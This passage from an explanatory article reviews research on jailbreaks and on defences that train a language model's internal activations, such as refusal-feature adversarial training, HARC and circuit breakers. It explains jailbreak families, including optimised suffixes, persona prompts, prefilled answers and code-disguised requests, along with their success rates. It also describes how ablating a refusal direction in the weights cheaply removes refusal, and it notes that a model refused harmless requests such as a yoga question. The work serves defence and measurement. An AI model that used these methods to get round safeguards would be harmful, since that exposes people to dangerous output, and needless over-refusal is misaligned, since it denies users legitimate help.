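# What the robustness of representation-level jailbreak defences shows about how jailbreaks work

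## Refusal, jailbreaks and defences that train a model's internal activations

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Developers usually fine-tune chat models to follow instructions but decline harmful requests, such as those for malware or bomb-making instructions. The training to decline has proved fragile. Adding a meaningless string after the request, setting it in a role-play story or forging the first line of the answer can make the model comply. One common diagnosis is that safety training mostly suppresses harmful capabilities rather than removing them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) draws this diagnosis from earlier research on fine-tuning and interpretability.

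In 2024 several groups responded with defences that act on a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and writing an answer. Some of these defences held up against attacks not used in their training, so they offer evidence about jailbreaks as well as protection.

### How researchers count successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, define it as follows. Let $y$ be a harmful behaviour, $x_1, \dots, x_N$ the prompts that an attack method $g$ generates for it, and $f_T(x_i)$ the first $T$ tokens (word fragments) of the target model's answer. A classifier $c$, the judge, returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not. Then

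$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big).$$

HarmBench counts a clear attempt as a success, even a keylogger whose code is broken, because the benchmark is meant to test a model's safeguards and not its programming. The length of the answer, $T$, also affects the ASR. With the phrase-matching judges of earlier papers, Mazeika and colleagues could shift the ASR by up to 30% by changing $T$ alone, and they fixed it at 512 tokens.

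The measured attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) used eight judges to score the same 1,040 answers from Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, obtained with GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string to the request. The ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% across judges. HarmBench's classifier rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable, OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable, and a single human annotator found hardly any difference. Some of the disagreement came from errors, since the moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

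Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate how such errors affect the measured ASR. If a fraction $\alpha$ of attacks truly succeed, and the judge flags a share TPR of the successes and a share FPR of the failures, the expected ASR is $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$. Two equally vulnerable models can therefore get different scores if the judge has different error rates on their answers. In one example, both models have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected scores are 60% and 46%.

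They also point out that papers count attempts differently. A request with a 1% chance of success on any single try will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$. When they sent Llama-2-7B a set of 160 unmodified requests, sampled 50 answers to each at a high randomness setting and counted any success, they got an ASR of 83% with no jailbreak at all. (Many requests in that set were not very harmful, by their own account, so the figure flatters the method.)

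The 2024 defence papers report different attack success rates for the same attack, GCG, on the same undefended model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rate is 44.5% in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), 27.1% in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) and 19.7% in the paper by Sheshadri and colleagues. Comparing defended models across papers is therefore not very informative. It is more useful to compare a defence with a control that went through the same evaluation in the same paper.

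### Activations, directions and projections

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, keeps one running vector for each token of the text. This is the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it:

$$\mathbf{x}^{(l+1)} = \mathbf{x}^{(l)} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. Layers only add to this vector, so what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless something cancels it.

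Many researchers think that models encode features, meaning properties of the input such as its sentiment or its language, as directions in this space. How strongly a feature is present is then a single number, the projection of the activation onto the feature's direction. (A model may well represent more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, in which case the directions cannot all be at right angles.)

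To find a direction for refusal, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used difference in means. They ran a model on harmful and on harmless instructions, averaged the activations in each group and subtracted:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}}\mathbf{x}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}}\mathbf{x}(t), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}} = \frac{\mathbf{r}}{\|\mathbf{r}\|}.$$

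Suppose the residual stream had two dimensions instead of thousands, and that harmful instructions had an average activation of (5, 5) and harmless ones (2, 1). The difference is $\mathbf{r}$ = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is (0.6, 0.8). If a new instruction has activation (6, 3), its projection onto $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6. The harmful average projects to 7 and the harmless average to 2, so by this measure the new instruction looks harmful.

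Directional ablation removes that component:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}.$$

In the example, subtracting 6 × (0.6, 0.8) from (6, 3) leaves (2.4, −1.8), whose projection onto $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is zero. The subtraction does not change the component at right angles to $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. The opposite intervention adds $\mathbf{r}$, which would move the average harmless activation from (2, 1) to (5, 5), the harmful average.

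Setting the component to zero doesn't quite match a harmless prompt, though, which would have a value of 2 in the example. Yu and colleagues saw performance drop in small early experiments when they zeroed the component. For their attack, they use a variant that resets it to its average on harmless prompts.

### One direction for refusal

Arditi and colleagues tried both interventions on 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate direction at every layer and every template token after the user's instruction. They kept the candidate that best prevented refusal when ablated and caused it when added, with little other change in behaviour.

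Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Ablating the chosen direction at every layer and token sharply reduced refusal rates, and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for the physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not help because yoga can be dangerous.

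The same ablation can be built permanently into a model's weights. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this costs less than $5 in computing. In the largest model of each family, the edit changed scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by at most 1.4 points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

The edited Qwen 7B had an ASR of 79.2% on HarmBench. Llama-2 7B had an ASR of 79.9% without its default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) and 22.6% with it, while Llama-2 70B had 62.9% without and 4.4% with. So "removes refusal" is too strong for the Llama-2 models, which could still refuse when given the system prompt. The basic effect is still hard to doubt, because when Wan and colleagues repeated the ablation on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, it beat GCG by at least 58 points under all eight of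 their judges.

None of this shows what the direction means. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction for what it does and allow that it may stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing with a simple name. They present the result as an existence proof, and later work has complicated it:

- *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes whole cones of refusal directions, with up to five dimensions, in every model tested.
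- *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and finds them geometrically distinct, although steering along any of them gives much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too much.
- Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a jailbroken model may still register a request as harmful while it complies.

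The original recipe remains in use on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for instance, applies it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Ablation also requires access to a model's internals, which a person typing a jailbreak prompt doesn't have, so whether the prompt has the same internal effect must be tested separately. Arditi and colleagues tested one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. The suffix lowered the projection of harmful requests onto the refusal direction to about the level of harmless ones, while a random suffix of the same length did not. The adversarial suffix also shifted the attention of the components that normally write to that direction from the request to the suffix. These results are suggestive, but they come from a single example, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge.

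### The attacks and the access they need

Attacks differ most in how much access to the model the attacker needs. Some require the weights, which anyone can download for an open model, while others require only an ordinary chat window. The last column below gives the attack success rate (ASR) that Zou and colleagues measured on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B before adding their defence.

| Attack family | What it does | Access it needs | ASR, Llama-3-8B / Mistral-7B |
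|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes (GCG) | Searches for a string that, after the request, makes a compliant answer likely | Weights, for gradients; some suffixes transfer to closed models | 44.5% / 88.7% |
| Prompts rewritten by another model (PAIR) | An attacker model revises the request in response to the target's replies | Queries only | 18.7% / 69.5% |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | Mutates and recombines prompts, keeping the most promising | The target's output probabilities | 3.7% / 93.4% |
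| Human templates | Wraps the request in text that people wrote and found effective | A chat window | 8.3% / 77.4% |
| Prefilled answers | Supplies the opening of the model's own answer | Weights, or a service that lets users write the opening | 84.9% / 95.0% |
| Optimised input embeddings | Replaces input tokens with freely adjustable vectors that need not match any text | Weights | 80.4% / 92.1% |
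| Multi-turn conversations | Spreads the request over several messages | A chat window | No figure |

Directional ablation is an attack that requires access to the model's weights, and Yu and colleagues use it as one. Zou and colleagues call the embedding attack an unrealistically strong threat model. They include it, along with other attacks on internal states, to represent the worst case.

An attack's success also depends heavily on the target model. Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 12.4% of requests with no attack and to a smaller share with AutoDAN or the human templates, perhaps because their style had become a cue for refusal. On Mistral-7B, AutoDAN was nearly as effective as prefilling.

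### Training on activations instead of prompts

One defence is to generate jailbreak prompts and train the model to refuse them. Mazeika and colleagues did this with GCG prompts, calling their method R2D2. GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B, previously among the most robust open models. But finding a single GCG prompt took about 20 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model, so they had to reuse and update a fixed pool of prompts. The protection was also weaker against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, so training a model to refuse one kind of jailbreak prompt does not necessarily teach it much about refusing others.

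Three defences from 2024 work on the model's activations instead. Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT), by Yu and colleagues, trains a model to refuse harmful requests while its refusal direction is ablated. Circuit breakers, by Zou and colleagues, retrain the model so that the activations behind harmful answers become orthogonal to those in the original model. Latent adversarial training (LAT), in the version by Sheshadri and colleagues, uses an optimiser to push the residual stream towards a harmful answer, in any direction up to a size limit, and trains the model to refuse anyway.

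All three defences were tested on language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and none requires running a prompt attack such as GCG during training. But each assumes the weakness lies in a particular place, whether in one direction, in the states that produce harmful text, or somewhere within a given distance of the normal activations. A defence can work for reasons its designers did not have in mind. If training against one of these internal changes makes a model robust to attacks as different as a meaningless suffix and a forged opening line, what have researchers learned about the attacks?

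## The view that jailbreaks suppress a refusal direction

Very different attacks may do the same thing inside the model. If a single direction in the residual stream controls refusal, a meaningless suffix and a role-play story may both succeed by shrinking the activation's component along that direction. This is the targeted account of jailbreaks, and Yu and colleagues make the strongest case for it. They argue that adversarial attacks share a "universal mechanism", the ablation of the refusal direction, and they designed ReFAT to train models to withstand this ablation.

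### The evidence from successful attacks

Yu and colleagues ran four attacks (GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a fixed set of human-written templates) on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, starting from 400 harmful requests. They looked at the residual stream at the last token of the user's turn, just before the model starts to answer. For each attack they kept the requests on which it had succeeded and measured how far, on average, the attack had moved the activations. Let $\mathcal{D}_A$ be those requests, $A(x)$ the attacked version of request $x$, and $\mathbf{h}^{(l)}$ the activation at layer $l$. The mean adversarial shift is

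$$\mathbf{r}_A^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_A|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_A}\mathbf{h}^{(l)}(A(x)) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_A|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_A}\mathbf{h}^{(l)}(x).$$

They measured the cosine similarity between this shift and the reverse of the refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmful requests average (5, 5) and the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). If an attack moves the average to (2, 3), the shift is (−3, −2). Its cosine similarity with (−0.6, −0.8) is about 0.94, so the attack has moved the requests almost straight back along the refusal direction.

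The shifts from all four attacks lined up with the reversed refusal direction on all three models, significantly more than with a direction computed from a random split of the prompts. On Llama-3-8B, the alignment was visible at every layer except the earliest.

To test whether this movement causes the jailbreak, they took the successful attack prompts and put the refusal component back while the model ran:

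$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}(A(x)) - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{h}(A(x)) + \bar{\mathbf{r}},$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{r}}$ is the average component of the same requests without the attack. Success rates dropped dramatically for every attack.

In the remaining analysis, they tested how close ablation comes to the most harmful change an attacker could make to the activations. For requests that a model refused, they perturbed the residual stream with 99 random vectors and the refusal direction, all of length 1. They ranked the 100 perturbations by how much each lowered a safety score, which compares the probabilities of a refusal and of a compliant answer. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. They concluded that ablation could replace the compute-intensive search for a worst-case perturbation that adversarial training usually needs.

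### Training a model to refuse without the direction

ReFAT's training procedure runs as follows.

1. Every 4 training steps, compute the refusal direction afresh at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless training prompts. The weights change during training, so a direction computed at the start would go out of date.
2. With probability 0.5, remove that direction from the activations of the harmful prompts in the batch. In practice the removal worked best over the last 50% or 75% of the layers.
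3. Train the model to refuse the harmful prompts, whether or not the direction is there.
4. In the same step, train it to answer harmless prompts normally, with no ablation. This is the utility loss, which keeps the model from refusing everything.

With $p$ for the probability of ablation, $\mathbf{H}(x)$ for the activations, $\mathbf{R}$ for the refusal directions across layers, and $\mathcal{D}_r$ and $\mathcal{D}_u$ for the harmful and harmless training pairs, the loss is

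$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_r}\!\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,\mathbf{H}(x)-\mathbf{R})\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_r}\!\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,\mathbf{H}(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_u}\!\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,\mathbf{H}(x))\big].$$

The training data were 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 benign requests that sound risky. One epoch was enough, and more epochs tended to raise attack success again. Step 1 needs only a few extra forward passes, so ReFAT used about 1.5 forward passes for each one in ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 2,566 for R2D2, which runs GCG during training. The finished model runs without ablation.

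The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after ReFAT, averaged over three judges.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 → 7.6 | 41.1 → 5.8 | 28.7 → 5.2 |
| GCG | 27.1 → 13.3 | 63.5 → 16.6 | 61.4 → 11.6 |
| PAIR | 29.9 → 11.5 | 69.7 → 21.8 | 38.4 → 8.8 |
| AutoDAN | 2.1 → 0.9 | 77.4 → 28.5 | 13.0 → 6.5 |
| Human templates | 7.1 → 5.5 | 72.9 → 6.5 | 26.2 → 9.9 |
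| Directional ablation | 53.3 → 10.4 | 85.6 → 21.1 | 92.8 → 18.8 |

General ability hardly declined. MMLU scores moved by less than a point. Compliance with harmless requests that sound risky fell by 4 points on Mistral-7B and by less than 1 point on Gemma-7B, but rose slightly on Llama-3-8B.

These are large falls, and ReFAT's training included no GCG or PAIR prompts. But some of the improvement has little to do with jailbreaks. The original Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 41% of requests without any attack, and ordinary refusal training on the same data also lowered several of its rates. On Llama-3-8B, however, refusal training without ablation gave almost no protection against GCG or PAIR, so the ablation step seems to matter there.

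The table also counts against the strong version of the account, in which these attacks do nothing except ablate the refusal direction. If that were so, a model that withstands ablation should withstand the attacks about as well. On the original Llama-3-8B, ablation succeeded about twice as often as GCG. After ReFAT, GCG succeeded slightly more often than ablation (13.3% against 10.4%), and so did PAIR. On Mistral-7B, AutoDAN overtook ablation after ReFAT. The attacks must therefore also do something other than ablate the refusal direction. Some of the GCG prompts that still worked pushed the model into another language or a slangy register.

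Sample answers from the ReFAT-trained Llama hint at what the refusal direction does. With the direction ablated, both the original model and the trained one opened in a breezy, cooperative tone, but the original then answered the harmful request while the trained model refused it. In these examples at least, ablation still changed how the trained model's answer began but no longer prevented the refusal.

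### Are the three analyses good evidence?

The mean shift uses only successful attacks, which by definition end without a refusal. If the refusal direction only tracks whether the model is about to refuse, the component along it will be low before any harmful answer, however the attack obtained that answer. For example, a prompt could disguise its request so well that the model never detected anything harmful. Nothing would then trigger a refusal, so the component would be low and the shift would point the same way as if the attack had acted on refusal directly.

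In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue against Yu and colleagues that jailbreak prompts may resemble harmless prompts at the last token only because the model accepts both.

Failed attacks are the natural control here, but Arditi and colleagues compared their single suffix only with a random string. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer by ranking suffixes by how often they work. The three most successful suffixes made harmful prompts much less similar to the refusal direction, while the three least successful barely changed the similarity, so the reduction is not the same for every odd string. This result still fits either reading, since less refusal in the answers goes with less refusal in the activations. More tellingly, suffixes also transferred better when they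 moved activations a long way at right angles to the refusal direction, so that direction does not capture everything that makes a suffix effective.

Restoring the refusal direction is an intervention, so it doesn't have the selection problem. But adding this direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. It could therefore stop a jailbreak whether or not the jailbreak had suppressed the direction, so its success tells us little about how the jailbreak worked.

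The two operations are nearly the same. In the two-dimensional example, restoring an average harmless prompt to the harmful projection of 7 moves it from (2, 1) to (5, 5), the same point it reached when the full refusal vector was added.

The argument could still hold if restoration left the answers to harmless prompts intact, because its effect on jailbreaks would then depend on something harmful still present in the jailbreak prompts. Yu and colleagues report that scores on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, barely changed under intervention, but the paper is inconsistent about which intervention they used. The text refers to the formula for restoration, but the table labels the rows as ablation, which would do little to a harmless prompt anyway. If they used restoration, the result is important and somewhat at odds with the yoga example. Counting refusals of harmless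 prompts under restoration would settle the question.

The comparison with 99 random vectors is the weakest of the three. Llama-3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random unit vector is almost at right angles to any given direction. Their cosine similarity has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$. The best of 99 random vectors will typically have a similarity of only about 0.04 to the worst-case direction. If small perturbations act roughly linearly, a direction 87 degrees away from the worst one would usually have a larger effect than all 99. Ranking first therefore shows that the refusal direction matters more than a random one, which nobody doubted. A perturbation found by gradient descent would be the proper comparison.

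As printed, the safety score is the log-probability of refusing divided by the log-probability of complying. Both numbers are negative, so the score rises as refusal becomes less likely. The formula also adds the refusal direction where an attack would subtract it. These are probably notation errors, but they make it hard to tell from the paper exactly what the ranking measured.

### What survives

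Much of the account still holds. The fall in the refusal component is a robust finding. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also finds this decline under jailbreak prompts, and also concludes that ablation simulates the worst an attack can do. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) compared harmful prompts with their jailbroken versions under six attacks, apparently without limiting the comparison to successful jailbreaks. Every attack substantially lowered the activations' similarity to the refusal direction, by up to 83%. Some transfer between attacks also supports the account. According to *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026), Ball and colleagues (2024) found that a vector extracted from one class of jailbreaks could mitigate others.

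The success of the training is better evidence for this view than any of the three analyses, because the prediction behind it could have failed. If jailbreaks work by suppressing a refusal direction, training a model to refuse without that direction should protect it against prompts of quite different kinds, and it did. The result could still have another explanation, because training with the direction ablated may also teach a model to refuse more broadly.

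It is less clear how far this depends on ReFAT's exact recipe. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it has no official code and they could not reliably reproduce the reported results. They instead tested its successor, DeepRefusal, the method from *Beyond Surface Alignment*, which ablates the refusal direction at random layers and tokens during training. Across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, average attack success ranged from 10.9% to 47.5% before DeepRefusal was applied and from 1.8% to 7.4% afterwards. DeepRefusal also trains against forged opening lines, so the drop can't be attributed to ablation alone.

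Activation along the refusal direction seems to be low in many successful jailbreaks, and artificially lowering it seems to be enough to jailbreak a model. More evidence is needed that attacks act on this direction first, that they act on nothing else, and that the model comes to represent the request as harmless.

### More than one refusal direction

The claim that there is a single refusal direction has held up least well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for a direction by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. Their loss was based on much the same criteria that Arditi and colleagues had used to choose among their candidate directions.

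They then extended the search from single directions to cones. A cone with basis vectors $\mathbf{b}_1,\dots,\mathbf{b}_N$, all at right angles to one another, contains every mixture with non-negative weights:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\mathbf{b}_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i\ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{\mathbf{0}\}.$$

The training pushes every direction in the cone to control refusal. The researchers checked this by sampling 256 directions from each cone and ablating them one at a time. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions had little effect. Larger Qwen 2.5 models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones.

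A cone might still be one mechanism that many overlapping directions happen to influence, and right angles do not rule this out. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one refusal direction, a second at right angles to it also grew weaker in later layers, because a transformer's layers are not linear. They therefore set a stricter test. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer, ablating one leaves the activation's cosine similarity to the other unchanged:

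$$\cos\!\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)},\lambda\big)=\cos\!\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)},\lambda\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \cos\!\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)},\mu\big)=\cos\!\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)},\mu\big).$$

Several refusal directions approximately passed this test. Ablating more of these directions together jailbroke Gemma 2 2B more often, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the usual difference-in-means direction.

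A model can have several independent refusal directions and still stop refusing when an attacker removes just one. Suppose, as a toy example, that a model refuses whenever two signals add up to more than 4. A harmful request gives 3 and 3, and a harmless one gives 1 and 1. Removing either signal from the harmful request leaves 3, so the model complies. Adding 3 to either signal of the harmless request gives a total of 5, so the model refuses. Each signal looks like *the* refusal signal when tested alone, and neither is a backup for the other. Coalson and Hong describe ordinary safety training this way and call it fail-open, meaning that refusal involves several features but losing one is enough to stop it.

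Prompts can also suppress these other directions. Wollschläger and colleagues added suppression of one of the independent directions to the usual GCG objective, and the resulting suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. An attacker can therefore use the direction, but the result doesn't show that ordinary jailbreaks do. They note that they trained all their directions towards the same target answers, which they had produced by intervening on the difference-in-means direction. The search may therefore have missed mechanisms that work differently.

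The number of directions may also depend on how developers write refusals. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), models learned to refuse with 8 or 16 different opening phrases. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by up to 55 percentage points with 8 openings and by up to 37.5 with 16. More varied openings also raised the stable rank of the training signal, a measure of how many dimensions it effectively occupies. If chat models mostly decline with the same few words, we should perhaps expect a single dominant direction, which might reflect the training data more than refusal in general.

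### Harmfulness and refusal

The most serious revision is to what these directions mean. Yu and colleagues suppose that ablating the refusal direction makes the model represent a harmful request as benign. But Zhao and colleagues found that classifying a request as harmful and preparing to refuse it are separate steps, at least in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of the template tokens that follow it. Activations at the first position clustered mostly by whether the instruction was harmful, even when the model responded wrongly. At the second, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. When the researchers deleted the template tokens, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on plain harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9%.

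A difference in means at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. On Llama-2 their cosine similarity is only about 0.1, yet adding either to a harmless request can produce a refusal. To distinguish their effects, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, so that "No" meant the request was harmless. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to flip the answer from "No" to "Certainly", which means it changed the model's judgement of the request. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", so its main effect was to make the response sound like a refusal.

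They then tested whether a jailbroken model still represents the request as harmful, by classifying successful jailbreaks as harmful or harmless from the activations at the instruction's last token alone. On Llama-3-8B, this method flagged 91% of the GCG suffixes and all of the human-written templates as harmful, but only 65% of the prompts that used persuasion. On Llama-2-7B, it flagged only 42% of the persuasion prompts. So many jailbreaks lower refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, and some persuasive ones seem to change that representation. The pattern was weaker on Qwen2-7B, where the method flagged only 53.5% of the templates.

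*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) extended this work by measuring both directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B under three attacks: PAIR; DAN, which gives the model a persona; and CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, the measurements on the prompt differed between the three attacks.

| Prompt | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
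|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active |
| DAN | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed |

In the PAIR result, the refusal direction is active and the jailbreak still succeeds. This is hard to reconcile with the original account, and with HARC's own introduction, which states that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues found instead that PAIR moves activations against the refusal direction, as did Coalson and Hong. The papers differ in the model, the layer and the prompts used to compute the direction, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Restoring or ablating the refusal direction at the layer where it is active during PAIR attacks would show whether its activity there affects the answer.

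Chua and colleagues also averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the model's answer. Under DAN and PAIR, both directions became strongly active again, about as much as when the model wrote harmful text in reply to a plain request. They interpret this to mean that the model detects harmful content as it writes it, but too late to change its response.

### A defence built on two directions

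HARC stands for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, and it tries to make each direction bring the other along. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the activation and the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the similarity to the refusal direction at the end of the template. On harmful prompts, training minimises

$$L_h = \max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}}),$$

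which is zero once both similarities reach a margin $m$. On harmless prompts the loss penalises any positive similarity. The same terms apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer. Two further terms train explicit refusals and hold the model close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts. As in ReFAT, the directions move during training, so the method recomputes them every 200 steps and blends the new ones with the old.

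"Coupling" is a slightly strong name, since no term in the loss links the two similarities. The loss raises both on the same prompts, and any link between them has to be learned. The two directions did become much more alike in the trained layers.

The next table gives attack success in percent for the original model, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, and HARC. PAP rewrites a request persuasively, and DeepInception places it inside nested fiction. The last row is the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that each model refused.

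| | Llama-3.1-8B: original / fine-tuned / HARC | Qwen-2.5-7B: original / fine-tuned / HARC |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0 / 4.7 / 6.0 | 74.8 / 15.7 / 14.0 |
| PAP | 65.5 / 3.7 / 1.0 | 72.8 / 27.5 / 4.0 |
| DeepInception | 24.5 / 9.0 / 1.0 | 63.7 / 9.0 / 1.0 |
| CodeAttack | 35.0 / 45.5 / 29.0 | 41.7 / 50.5 / 34.0 |
| Harmless requests refused | 10.9 / 23.9 / 3.5 | 9.1 / 33.9 / 2.6 |

HARC reduced attack success on both models, and on Llama-3.1-70B it brought the success rates of the first three attacks below 1%. But on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, ordinary fine-tuning achieved most of the same reduction and did slightly better than HARC against PAIR. HARC's clearer advantage on that model is that it leads to far fewer refusals of harmless requests. This fits the idea that HARC sharpens an existing distinction between harmful and harmless requests, while ordinary fine-tuning makes the model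 more likely to refuse requests of all kinds. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attacks designed with knowledge of the defence (adaptive attacks), and that an attacker with access to the weights could undo it with about 160 harmful training examples.

Coalson and Hong found some independent evidence that attacks act unevenly on several directions. They trained Llama-3-8B to refuse while ablating a growing set of refusal directions, and measured how much each attack suppressed the first five. GCG suppressed all five by 10 to 15%, while AutoDAN and PAIR suppressed the first two by 53 to 58% and the other three by 25 to 45%. The pattern may not hold for models without this training, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that all attacks do the same thing.

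The targeted account can accommodate these results if it allows for a few directions and for attacks that suppress different ones. CodeAttack is hard to explain even then. Its prompts look harmless on both directions, training with HARC hardly moved them, and its success rate fell only from 35% to 29% on Llama-3.1-8B. Chua and colleagues explain that their loss can only strengthen a signal that is already there. CodeAttack may therefore not be suppressing anything. A low value on the harmfulness direction could mean that the attack pushed the signal down or that the model never learned to recognise harm in that form, and the measurement can't distinguish the two. They propose including such prompts when computing the directions, which is how one would fix a gap in coverage.

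## The view that harmful answers share an internal state

A prompt can disguise its request, as CodeAttack's prompts do, but a successful jailbreak must still produce a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues based circuit breakers on this observation. They claim that the activations a model uses to produce a harmful answer do not depend on the attack that elicited it. If so, a defence can act on those activations regardless of the prompt.

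The targeted account describes the stage when the model reads the prompt and the jailbreak lowers refusal. Zou and colleagues focus on the later stage, when the model writes its answer token by token. In their view, ordinary safety training adds refusal states but leaves the harmful states in place, so an attack that gets past refusal can still reach the harmful ones.

Both claims could be true, but they imply different defences. Developers should make refusal harder to suppress if that is how jailbreaks work. If harmful answers share an internal state, developers can make that state unusable, whether or not a jailbreak suppresses refusal. They would then need examples of harmful answers, but not of all the prompts that might lead to them.

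### How circuit breakers work

The main version of the method, representation rerouting, has four steps.

1. Collect a circuit-breaker set of harmful text. Zou and colleagues had a model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers, then removed any that closely resembled HarmBench's behaviours.
2. Collect a retain set of text on which the model should not change. This contained ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound risky and, for Llama-3, examples of refusals.
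3. Run each example through the original model, whose weights stay fixed, and through a copy in training. Compare their activations at layers 10 and 20.
4. On harmful text, push the copy's activations towards a right angle with the original's. On retain text, keep the two close together.

The first step is harder with Llama-3, because it refuses most harmful requests and so seldom enters the state that the training is meant to change. To produce that state more often, the researchers deleted the request from some training examples and kept only the harmful answer. The average success rate across six attacks was 5.8% without these examples and 2.5% with them.

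Let $\mathbf{h}_{\text{orig}}$ and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}$ be the activations of the two models, $x_s$ a harmful example and $x_r$ a retain example. The rerouting loss and the retain loss are

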